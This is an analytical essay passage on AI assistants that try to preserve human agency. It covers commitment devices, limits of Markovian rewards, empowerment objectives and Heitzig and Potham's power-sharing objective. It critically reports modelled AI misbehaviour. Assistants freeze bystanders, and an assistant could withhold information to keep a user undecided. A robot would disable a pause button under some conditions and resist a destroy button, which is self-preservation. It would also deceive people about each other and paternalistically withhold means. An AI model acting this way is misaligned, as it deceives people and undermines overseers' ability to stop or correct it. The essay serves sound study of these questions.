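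The psychiatric case is easier to defend, because the later refusal may come from a person who temporarily lacks the capacity to decide. A gambler who wants to bet may well have capacity, and so does Alice when she asks for fast food. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gives a clearer example. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he is less idealistic, though neither ill nor addicted, and he asks for her consent. She must either break the promise she made to him when he was young or refuse what he wants now.

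No rule that always favours the earlier or the later self gives good answers in all these cases. GAMSTOP works reasonably well because the restriction is narrow, the person asks for it and the minimum period ends. The gambler can't bet on licensed sites for a year, but she can still change her mind about everything else.

Schrage's 2026 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, proposes building such commitments into AI agents. Schrage starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's view of a person as several selves who share a body but sometimes have different preferences. An agent that obeys the latest instruction in effect sides with whichever self gave it. In Schrage's example, a finance chief has told an agent to flag any supplier contract whose renewal would raise the price by more than 5%. At 11 p.m. the same executive tells it to renew one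 of these contracts anyway. The agent records the conflict and brings it back for a decision, rather than complying or refusing.

A written "charter" sets out what the agent may do alone, what it should question and when it should seek permission. Schrage also wants the executive to identify what has changed in an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off, rather than simply confirm a decision. Under a related device, "Reflective Escrow", the agent finishes a task but withholds the result until the person submits a revised instruction that changes one of those four things. Schrage would reserve such checks for decisions with serious consequences.

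Schrage recognises that an agent that fixes a snapshot of someone's preferences could lock her into the person she had already committed to being, so the sample charter explicitly authorises the executive to reconsider and reverse earlier decisions. This is a sensible improvement on both blind obedience and permanent refusal. But Schrage presents no experiment showing that the checks lead to better decisions, and a tired executive could easily invent a new assumption to get past them. The log also doesn't settle who decides at 11 p.m. if the renewal is due at midnight. Employers could also use a record of every broken resolution for surveillance, which is why Schrage says that employees must write their own charters.

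Requiring a reason also puts a burden on the later self that EU consumers don't face. If Alice has to explain her change of mind before the assistant will help, whether she gets her fast food depends on how persuasive she is. A waiting period would avoid this. Alice could set her rule for three months, limit it to fast food and choose in advance how long a cancellation takes to take effect. If she picked 24 hours, the rule would hold through a sudden craving, and she could still end it if her change of mind lasted.

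The assistant's refusal is also much milder than tying someone to a mast, as long as Alice can still phone the restaurant or walk there herself. If the assistant controlled her money, or if restaurants took orders only from assistants, her instruction not to help would let it keep her from a meal, and she would need a quicker way to revoke that instruction.

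## Assistants trained to keep people's options open

An assistant that only tried to keep Alice's options open wouldn't have to guess what she wants or decide which of her instructions to obey. Its objective would be goal-agnostic, working the same way whether she wanted salad or fast food. Most attempts to build such an assistant use reinforcement learning, but standard reward functions are poorly suited to this objective.

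### What a tenant could have done

A standard reward function is Markovian, which means each step's score depends only on the current state and action. Suppose two cities use the same housing software, and each has a North building and a South building. In the first city, only tenants in North may swap flats later, and in the second, only tenants in South may. Software meant to keep Ana's options open should put her in North in the first city and in South in the second.

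If Ana moves into North and never asks to swap, the states and actions are the same in both cities, so a Markovian reward gives the same total in both. The same is true if she moves into South. So if North scores higher than South in one city, it also scores higher in the other, where it is the wrong choice. Adding Ana's history to the state doesn't help, because her history is also the same in both cities, which differ only in what would have happened if she had asked to swap.

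Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks "modal", because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction that a system should always be *able* to return to its starting point, which it can obey without ever going back. They define a modal reward as a score that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function, the rule that determines what follows from each action. Their theorem has two parts:

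- In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks every way of behaving exactly as the modal reward does.
- No ordinary reward does this in all environments, unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that a single ordinary reward would have given the right rankings everywhere.

The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous", so its importance depends on whether interesting tasks are vacuous. The two cities show that keeping Ana's options open is not vacuous. Designers who know the city can work around the first part by listing the buildings that allow swaps and rewarding placements in them. Skalse and Abate reply that such lists are laborious to write, and that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments nobody has mapped. That reply is good for robots but weaker for a housing office, which wrote its own rules. But if the office changed its rules on swaps in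 June, software with the old list would keep putting tenants in North.

By the theorem's strict standard, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies, or ways of behaving, in the right order. An ordinary reward could express any task that only required one fixed policy to come out best. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

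### Tasks that need a memory, and tasks that need more

Some tasks defeat Markovian rewards even in a single known environment, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. A food bank would meet the same difficulty if it wanted to give Lena rice one week and fish the other, in either order. If each week's score depends only on the week and the crate, the totals are:

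| Plan | Total score |
|---|---|
| Rice, then fish (wanted) | rice in week 1 + fish in week 2 |
| Fish, then rice (wanted) | fish in week 1 + rice in week 2 |
| Rice twice (unwanted) | rice in week 1 + rice in week 2 |
| Fish twice (unwanted) | fish in week 1 + fish in week 2 |

The two wanted plans together contain the same four scores as the two unwanted ones, so they can't both score higher than both unwanted plans, whatever numbers the designer picks.

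The food bank can solve this by recording last week's crate in the state, but that doesn't work for Ana's swap. Another theorem by Abel and colleagues is closer to her problem. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits them all. The designer therefore has to know which environment the system will run in.

A Markovian reward also cannot express a rule that puts respect for choices first and better flats second, except in degenerate cases. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can combine several others only by adding them up with fixed weights. Suppose the software loses 1,000 points for overriding Ana and gains 3 for getting her a better flat. It will then accept a 0.2% risk of overriding her to get the better flat, because that risk lowers its expected score by only 2 points. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable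 risk but never to zero, whereas a strict priority rules out any avoidable risk. Researchers have built algorithms for strict priorities and for constraints, so a designer can use either without expressing it as a single reward.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of writing objectives. One, the reward machine, adds a small memory and would handle the food bank's crates. The most general can express any ranking of policies, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. They found no method that was both broadly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Their comparison also lets the designer choose the objective after seeing the environment, so it doesn't address the problem of the two cities. Solving that problem requires an objective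 that accounts for what would follow from actions that nobody takes.

### Influence measured in bits

The best-known objective of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced in *Empowerment*. They wanted one measure that would suit any animal or robot. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and they noticed that all three bring more options. They also drew on the board game Othello, where players do better on average when they have more moves available.

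They treat a person's actions as messages and the later state of the world, as she perceives it, as what arrives at the other end. The mutual information between the two measures how much the later state reveals about what she did. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information she could achieve with any mixture of actions:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

If each action has only one possible effect, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can bring about. Suppose Ana can request any of four flats.

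| What the assistant does | Ana's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Gets her the flat she requests | 2 bits |
| Lets her choose between two buildings and picks the flat itself | 1 bit |
| Follows her request half the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random | 0.45 bits |
| Gets her the best flat whatever she requests | 0 bits |

The assistant in the bottom row gets the highest score under an objective that measures only results, but it scores zero on empowerment because Ana would have ended up in the same flat even if she had asked for a different one.

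Empowerment improves on the bonus c. The software in the earlier example let Ana choose only if she was likely enough to choose well. Her empowerment doesn't depend on which flat she will pick, because the formula covers every mixture of actions she could take. An assistant that maximises it therefore gains nothing by overriding a bad choice or steering her towards a good one. But empowerment also ignores how good the options are, so a choice of four damp basements still gives her 2 bits.

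### Learning to follow the cook

Calculating empowerment exactly means working out the effects of every sequence of actions, which is hopeless in a complicated world. Early assistants estimated it by simulating random behaviour and measuring how widely the results varied. That worked in small grids. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method for larger settings, which trains the assistant in a loop:

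1. The assistant and a person act together while the computer records what they do and what happens.
2. One model learns to recognise which future states follow from the current state and both of their actions. A second model does the same without seeing the person's action.
3. The difference between the two models' estimates shows how much the person's action changed the likely future.
4. The assistant receives this difference as its reward, adjusts its behaviour, and the loop starts again.

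The tests used a grid where the assistant moves obstacles, and Overcooked, a game about preparing meals. In one cramped kitchen, teams with the new assistant scored 91 points on average, against 69 with an assistant that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant followed the cook's lead even when another plan looked quicker. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

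All the cooks were simulated, so these results can't show how people would feel about such help. The method also measures what Myers and colleagues call *effective* empowerment. They calculate mutual information from what the person tends to do, instead of from the best mixture of actions she could choose. This simplifies the calculation and gives less weight to states she never tries to reach, but it brings back a problem that the original measure avoided. Suppose Ana can choose between flats A and B. If she is equally likely to pick either, her effective empowerment is 1 bit. If she picks B nine times out of ten, it is 0.47 bits, and if she always picks B, it is zero, even though she could still choose A. An assistant could therefore raise its score by keeping her undecided, for instance by holding back a surveyor's report that would have settled her choice.

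Myers and colleagues prove that higher effective empowerment raises the minimum average reward that people can expect to achieve. The proof assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that people can eventually reach every state, and that their goals are spread evenly over those states. The last assumption is unrealistic for tenants, because very few of them want to live in a damp home.

### Finding the points where a person should decide

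Much the same team then adapted the idea to language-model coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong guess about what the programmer intended. If she accepts it, she has to spend time repairing it. The team wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop where the programmer had a decision to make.

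They look for these points by measuring how predictable the code is. Routine code reveals little about what the programmer is trying to do, so typing it herself gives her little influence. For training, they cut a finished program at a random place and use a language model to estimate the probability of each next piece of text. They multiply these probabilities until the product falls below a threshold, and train the assistant to write everything up to that point.

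Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 50%. The first three multiply to about 85%, and the fourth brings the product down to about 42%. The assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. Nobody has to label the decision points or tell the assistant what the program is for.

Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on a language model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems, then tested them with other language models playing the programmer. With the smallest of the three assistants, the simulated programmer succeeded more than twice as often as with the strongest alternative.

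They also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
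| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant. Participants also tended to find the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, 61% to 39%, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

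This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It is weaker evidence that the assistant gave them more control, because the study didn't measure who made the important decisions. After a pilot, Ellis and colleagues also chose a version for the user study that keeps writing until the product falls below one in sixteen, far lower than 80%, so what counted as a decision point depended partly on what people found pleasant to use.

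Predictability is only a rough guide to importance. A variable's name may be hard to predict but hardly matter, while storing passwords unencrypted may be easy to predict, because it is a common habit, and still be a serious mistake. An assistant trained this way would tend to let the programmer choose the name but write the code that stores passwords unencrypted itself.

Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that act on their own whenever a person's next step is predictable. On a housing application, such an assistant could usefully fill in Ana's address and date of birth. But if it predicted a 95% chance that she would choose flat A, it would enter that choice too. The programmers in the study could reject any suggestion, and Ana would need the same chance before the form was submitted.

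### Bystanders

Helping one person can leave another with less influence. A personal assistant could keep Ana's options open by reserving viewings at all four flats, and Omar then couldn't see any of them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) define bystander disempowerment as how much lower a bystander's effective empowerment is, added up over time, than it would have been under a reference assistant. In their experiments, this assistant acts at random.

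Yang and colleagues tested assistants in five-by-five grids containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere when they reach it. The assistant helps the user by moving boxes. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained two versions of every assistant. One version maximised the user's empowerment, estimated three steps ahead, and the other worked out the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither considered the bystander's interests.

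| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: empowerment objective | Layouts with disempowerment: goal objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made little difference to the weaker assistants but a very large difference to the strongest. Yang and colleagues think the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, which it could stop by freezing the bystander. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

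Some assistants reduced the bystander's influence indirectly. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The user's goal never appeared there, so freeing the bystander wouldn't have helped the user, and the assistant left the box where it was.

These percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. The program that generated the layouts placed boxes around the user, so the layouts aren't a random sample of shared spaces. A bystander who does worse than with a random assistant might still do better than with no assistant, since a random assistant sometimes moves boxes out of the way. Comparing the objectives is more informative than any single rate, because each objective was tested on the same layouts.

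An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. The one-sided assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. Somebody also has to decide how much each person's influence counts, a problem Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham address with an alternative measure of human power.

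Influence is much harder to measure in conversation than on a grid. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, concludes that severely disempowering conversations are a small share of the total, but that thousands of potentially disempowering ones happen every day. It warns that training for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment, and suggests that assistants check in with users from time to time. A count of available actions could miss much of this. If Lena asks a chatbot what to write to her sister and sends the answer unchanged, the count in bits stays the same, because she could still have written anything she liked.

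### Closing doors on purpose

People often exercise their agency by giving up options. They marry, take vows, train for one career and have children. Myers and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, noting that parents have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that makes it harder for people to become parents.

Suppose Omar can choose every week between working in two towns, which gives him 1 bit of empowerment a week. This week he could also sign on for a year at sea, after which he would have no such choice for 52 weeks. Seeing the offer raises this week's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58, because he now has three options. But if he accepts, he loses 52 bits. An assistant that adds up his weekly empowerment will hide the offer to protect his later choices if it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that he will accept, even though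 this might be the choice he cares about most.

One reply is that the assistant should look further ahead. If a year at sea qualifies Omar for four kinds of work instead of two, he will have 2 bits a week afterwards and will make up the loss within another year. This answer works well for many careers, since people gain abilities by sticking to something. It doesn't help with a vow, which people take partly to rule things out, or with a man who wants to go to sea and doesn't care what it leads to.

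Effective empowerment offers another reply, because it gives little weight to options that a person would never use. Parents who have no wish to travel lose hardly any of it by staying at home. But the measure also counts it as a loss when someone always makes the same choice. A nun who could leave her convent but stays every day has no effective empowerment over where she lives, because nobody learns anything from seeing her there. On Klyubin and colleagues' original measure, she still has one full bit of empowerment because she can leave.

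The objection also applies to Alice's request to be refused fast food. The request is a kind of self-binding contract, and an assistant that maximises her later options would ignore it. The assistant would then be favouring her later wish to be free over her earlier wish to be bound, so it doesn't avoid choosing between them. A designer could forbid the assistant to obstruct commitments that people make knowingly, but that would be a side constraint that doesn't follow from the goal of empowerment.

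### Sixteen wallpapers and four flats

Choosing among sixteen wallpapers gives Ana 4 bits of empowerment, and choosing among four flats gives her 2. So an assistant that can offer her only one of these choices will let her pick the wallpaper and assign her the flat. Klyubin and colleagues recognised that their measure ignores usefulness. In their example, a creature that lives in darkness but can produce a flash of light gains empowerment from the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

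Economists had met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered three plausible conditions for ranking sets of options:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more freedom.

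They proved that anyone who accepts all three conditions must rank sets by counting the options, a principle they call naive. If the options are flats, the first condition implies that a garden flat alone offers as much freedom as a damp basement alone. By the third condition, adding a flat on the square to both leaves them tied. Replacing the flat on the square with a second basement in the same way leaves another tie, so two good flats offer no more freedom than two basements. With a third basement, the basements offer more freedom than the two good flats.

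Sen and others replied that a measure of freedom must account for people's preferences. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu develop one version of this idea, calling an option essential if removing it would reduce a person's freedom. On one interpretation, an option is essential if a reasonable person might consider it the best available. If no reasonable person would choose a basement when a garden flat is available, adding basements to Ana's list gives her no more freedom. The assistant doesn't need to know what Ana wants, but it needs a view about what people like her might reasonably want, so it is no longer entirely goal-agnostic.

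To compare two sets, Puppe and Xu pool their options and count how many essential ones each set contributes. But this ranking can be circular. Suppose one set contains three basements in different streets, another contains two houseboats, and a third contains one garden flat. Some people would choose each basement over the houseboats, and some would choose each houseboat over the garden flat, but nobody would choose a basement over the garden flat. The basements then rank above the houseboats, the houseboats above the garden flat, and the garden flat above the basements.

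- Against the houseboats, all three basements are essential, so the basements win by 3 to 2.
- Against the garden flat, both houseboats are essential, so the houseboats win by 2 to 1.
- Against the basements, only the garden flat is essential, so it wins by 1 to 0.

No objective function can represent that ranking. Puppe and Xu conclude that measuring freedom requires more information, such as how similar the options are or how strongly people prefer one to another.

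Designers of empowering assistants already make some of these judgements when they decide what counts as a different state. If the description of Ana's situation includes her address but not her walls, the sixteen wallpapers don't count as different options. This is sensible for a housing office, since most people would agree that the address matters more. Choosing what to include is harder for a general assistant, because a detail that is trivial to one person may be important to another. An interior designer, for example, might care more about the wallpaper.

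It may also help to stop maximising people's options. An office could require its software to show every tenant at least two flats that meet her stated needs, and judge allocations on other grounds. Adding wallpapers or hiding an offer of work at sea would not help the software meet that requirement. It could still do so by showing one good flat and one that nobody would take, so someone would have to check the flats it showed.

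## An objective that shares out human power

Requiring software to show every tenant two suitable flats doesn't settle what it should do when it can give Ana more choice only by giving Omar less. Maximising one person's influence is the wrong solution, because some of the assistants that Yang and colleagues tested reduced the influence of bystanders whom their objective ignored.

The fullest attempt so far to capture everyone's agency in one function is *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham. They define power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. They want AI systems to increase people's power over the long term, above all for those who have the least.

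### An earlier penalty for lost options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, had already proposed adding agency to an AI system's objective. They argue that a system built only to satisfy people's intentions will tend to simplify those intentions, because simple ones are easier to satisfy.

In one simulation, a person chooses 10,000 times among four options that pay equally well in the long run. The value she puts on each option drifts at random, and without an AI system she keeps choosing all four. When an AI system nudges up the value she puts on whichever option it currently rates best, she ends up choosing the same option almost every time, even though each nudge is only a two-hundredth as strong as the random drift.

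Mitelut and colleagues therefore add an agency term to the usual score for doing what a person wants. The agency term adds up the value of the goals open to people after the system acts, and multiplies a goal's value by a penalty factor if that value has fallen. They hope that no economic gain could then make up for a lost goal.

The formula doesn't achieve this. Suppose flats A and B are worth 10 and 7 to Ana, and the office can raise A's value to 18 by withdrawing B. B is then worth zero, so multiplying it by the penalty factor has no effect. The agency term rises from 17 to 18. A designer could fix this by penalising the size of the drop in value instead.

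The restriction to goals that promote well-being would be harder to repair, because somebody has to judge whether living in flat B promotes well-being. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems must increasingly evaluate effects on agency themselves, since people won't be able to follow the consequences of what a superhuman system does. They accept that evaluating these effects for everyone may be impossible to compute, and suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a checklist.

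A reader of an online summary of the paper *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people value agency, so an AI that learned human values would learn to protect it. The reply was that human values are flexible and agency needs priority outside the normal optimisation. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories supports the reply, because a system that serves someone's values may also be able to change them. But giving agency priority requires defining it independently of what the person currently values.

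### One person's power

Heitzig and Potham start with a list of possible goals. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Ana lives in flat B. For each goal, the system estimates C, the chance that she would attain it if it were hers, given how she, other people and the system would behave. It does this without trying to learn which goal she actually has. Each step of delay in reaching a goal lowers C slightly.

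It then combines these chances into her individual power, I, measured in bits:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The parameter ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2, which means squaring each chance. If Ana wants one of four flats and delay doesn't matter, the formula gives these results:

| What the system does | Chance of getting the flat she wants | Ana's power |
|---|---|---|
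| Follows her request | 100%, whichever she wants | 2 bits |
| Follows it half the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random | 62.5%, whichever she wants | 0.64 bits |
| Assigns her the best flat regardless | 100% if she wants that flat, otherwise zero | 0 bits |

The formula follows from a list of axioms, four of which do most of the work:

- **Neutrality.** Only the chances matter, not which goals they belong to. A damp basement counts as much as a garden flat.
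- **Reliability preference.** Moving some chance from a goal that is harder to attain to one that is easier increases power.
- **Delay invariance.** Delaying all goals equally never changes which of two situations gives a person more power.
- **Composition additivity.** Power from unrelated choices adds up. Four flats and two clinic appointments give 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

Given some technical conditions, the second and third axioms force the system to raise each chance to a power greater than 1, and the fourth forces it to use the logarithm.

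Neutrality is the axiom that protects unwise goals. The reliability preference is less attractive. It implies that an assistant should raise Ana's chance of getting an ordinary flat from 70% to 80% even if this lowers her chance of getting a houseboat from 30% to 20%, because the sum of the squared probabilities rises from 0.58 to 0.68. That makes sense if the aim is to let people plan with confidence, but it works against anyone with an unusual or difficult ambition.

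### Sharing power between people

The next step combines everyone's individual power into P, the present power of the whole group:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

Here ξ sets how strongly the objective opposes inequality. With ξ at 1, Ana and Omar might share four bits in these ways:

| Ana | Omar | Sum inside the brackets | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 | 0.68 |
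| 4 bits | 0 bits | 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625 | −0.09 |

A smaller sum gives a higher score. Each extra bit halves a person's term, so Omar's first bit removes 1/2 from the sum, his second removes 1/4 and his third only 1/8. A bit therefore raises the score more when it goes to the person who has fewer.

This shape comes from an axiom of inequality aversion, under which moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the stronger person doesn't end up with less than the other. Under another axiom, "disempowerment focus", a person's term shrinks towards zero as her power grows without limit.

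The table also shows why the system usually splits resources equally. If each £100 lets a person settle one more yes-or-no question, Ana and Omar have four bits to share from £400, and giving them £200 each scores highest. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, proves that the equal split is best whenever each extra pound adds no more power than the one before.

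The result can change if a resource is much more useful whole than shared. Suppose full use of a van would give Ana or Omar one bit, but half the use would give each only a quarter of a bit. Sharing the van scores −0.75 and giving it to one person scores −0.58, so the system gives it to one person.

Heitzig and Potham also want to protect a person's last bit of choice, which they connect with minimal individual rights. If ξ is 1 and Ana and Omar each start with one bit, no increase in Omar's power can justify leaving Ana with none. But this protection can fail when more than one other person gains. If Lena also starts with one bit, giving her and Omar more than two bits each outweighs Ana's loss.

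Protecting Ana against k such people requires ξ to be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 20 for a city of a million. With ξ that high, the least powerful person's situation would dominate nearly every decision. Her protection is therefore strong when few people stand to gain, or when those people are already powerful, but it isn't a side constraint.

The formula also gives odd results if the number of people can change. Ana alone with two bits scores 2, and adding Omar, who also has two bits, lowers the score to 1. Heitzig and Potham calculate with a fixed population and acknowledge that questions of population ethics and of who counts as human would arise on a larger scale.

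### Later power and uncertain power

The last two steps treat time and uncertainty in much the same way as inequality. With two further parameters set to 1 for simplicity, long-term power is

L = −log₂ E [2^(−P now) + γ × 2^(−P next) + γ² × 2^(−P after that) + …]

where E means the expected value and γ, a number just below 1, makes later power count slightly less. One of the two hidden parameters, η, controls how strongly the objective favours steady power over time, and the other, ρ, how strongly it opposes uncertainty. Looking at a single moment, a certain P of 1 scores 1, while a coin toss between 2 and 0 scores only 0.68.

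This discourages taking away people's power now in return for more later, but doesn't rule it out. If we ignore the discount, eleven days with P at 1 give a sum of 5.5, while one day at 0 followed by ten at 2 gives 3.5, and a lower sum is better. A system could therefore justify a day of heavy restrictions by what people could do afterwards. Any objective that maximises autonomy has the same problem.

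### Why only "softly"

Heitzig and Potham's system picks actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, because they don't want it always to take the action with the highest score. A parameter β sets how much more likely. With β at 5, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely, and one that scores a tenth of a bit higher is only about 1.4 times as likely.

The proposal uses a soft maximiser because its measure of power will almost certainly miss something important, and the system's model of the world will contain errors. A full maximiser would search out actions that look empowering only because of these flaws. A soft maximiser's choices depend less on small differences in a score that may be wrong.

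Randomness can also be dangerous. The 2025 paper describes a robot that opens boxes of switches for people to use, and some of the switches would destroy the world. A soft maximiser has some chance of flipping one of those by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan as if it were quite error-prone and then act more precisely than it had assumed.

### How such a system would behave

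The 2025 paper includes a small experiment in which a robot and a simulated person share a grid. A locked door that the person can't open blocks the way to part of it. The robot doesn't know where the person wants to go, so it counts every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment doesn't test how the robot would share power among several people, because it includes only one.

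Most of the other predictions come from mathematical examples. The first concerns menus. An objective based on empowerment would offer Ana as many distinct options as possible, but this one allows for her getting lost in a long list. Under a standard model of imperfect choice, with a moderate level of skill, the results look like this:

| Flats on the list | Chance she picks the one she wants | Her power |
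|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

The system would show her about six flats. She would still pick the wrong one 40% of the time, but the wider choice is worth more than the lost accuracy.

The system would also ask for confirmation. Suppose Ana can order one of two irreversible actions, gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and loses 1% of the value for each step of delay. If the system acts on her first order, her chance of getting what she wants, adjusted for delay, is 89%. Requiring the same order twice in a row raises this to 96.4%, but requiring it three times in a row lowers it to 95.8%. The system therefore asks her to confirm once and then obeys. The 2025 version recommended two confirmations because it left out the delay in the first round.

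As the error rate rises, the system asks for confirmation more often at first and then less often, because someone who errs very often may also fail to confirm a correct order. Asking also gives Ana time to change her mind before an irreversible action. But the system can't keep asking forever, because then she could never reach the goal.

The system would also make binding commitments. In the 2025 paper's example, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot just does A, she has no choice and zero bits of power. If it offers unlabelled buttons, she has to guess, which leaves her with −1 bit. If it commits to doing A when she presses the first button and B when she presses the second, she has one full bit. This is an argument for a housing office to publish its rules and stick to them. For similar reasons, the system would usually follow social norms, such as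 driving on the side of the road people expect.

A robot pursuing this objective would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because a pause only interrupts its help while destruction ends it permanently. Even the pause button isn't guaranteed to keep working. In one calculation, where a person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot keeps the pause button working only if the chance that she presses it at any step is below about one in eleven. It leaves a destroy button working only if she is very unlikely to use it.

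The calculations for commitments and for these buttons assume the robot always takes the highest-scoring action, so a soft maximiser would behave this way only most of the time.

The destroy button is the most troubling of these results for agency. A town might decide to manage its own housing, less efficiently, rather than depend on the software. The software would then have a reason to prevent people from carrying out that decision, because they could attain fewer goals without it. As a remedy for such dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might break down or start working against people, which would give it a reason to leave them able to manage without it.

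### False beliefs and withheld means

The system may also mislead people about one another. In another example from the 2025 paper, two people, here called Omar and Lena, can each insist or give way.

| | Omar's chance of attaining his goal | Lena's chance of attaining hers |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 17% | 17% |
| Omar insists and Lena gives way | 100% | 33% |
| Omar gives way and Lena insists | 33% | 100% |
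| Both give way | 75% | 75% |

If each knows what the other will do, one insists and the other gives way. The robot prefers the outcome in the last row, which is much more equal. It can get Lena and Omar to both give way by making each believe that the other will insist.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power as the objective measures it. This defence is weak because Omar gave way as a result of the system's lie about his situation, so the system decided the result. They also propose a better answer, which is to subtract points for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the system expects them to do.

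The objective can also justify withholding things that people might use to harm themselves. The 2025 paper considers a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. She can attain 100 goals while awake but only one in a coma. Having the pill adds at most one goal to the 100, while taking it permanently removes nearly all of them. With a discount of 1% per step, the robot gives her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below roughly one in a million.

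Few people would object to that, but the system would make the same comparison for a motorcycle or a dangerous marriage. The Court of Appeal let PC live with a husband who was a serious risk to her because the decision was hers. A system with this objective would weigh her choice against everything she might be unable to do if he injured her, and could easily decide to keep them apart. The objective's neutrality between goals protects a merely inefficient choice, such as flat B, much better than one that might reduce a person's later power.

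### Slips, bad choices and other people's business

For choices like flat B, the objective is still much better than the bonus c. It gives the software no reason to withdraw B because Ana is likely to choose it, or to steer her towards A. It also improves on effective empowerment, which fell when Ana's preferences were settled. Under this objective, her power is the same whether she is undecided or has always wanted B.

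The objective also partly answers Buchanan's objection, because the system only has to estimate how likely Lena would be to get a violin if she came to want one. It doesn't have to predict that she will want one.

But this requires a model of how people behave, and the model treats mistakes as noise. A person has a goal and, with some probability, presses the wrong button. A right to be wrong requires that knowingly taking a worse flat not count as an error, and in this model it doesn't. The model doesn't fit well when someone wanders around a market with no goal, or tries something to find out whether she likes it. A mistake that teaches Ana something has value only if it helps her attain more goals later.

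A person can also lose her choice if the model's estimate of her judgement is low. With ζ at 2, a choice between two flats gives Ana positive power only if her chance of picking the one she wants is above about 71%. Below that, the menu formula gives a higher score to offering her only one flat. Asking her to confirm would often avoid this, since it could raise a 70% chance to about 84% if the delay didn't matter. The objective also rewards the system for helping people decide better. Still, how much choice Ana gets depends on an estimate of her competence that she may never see.

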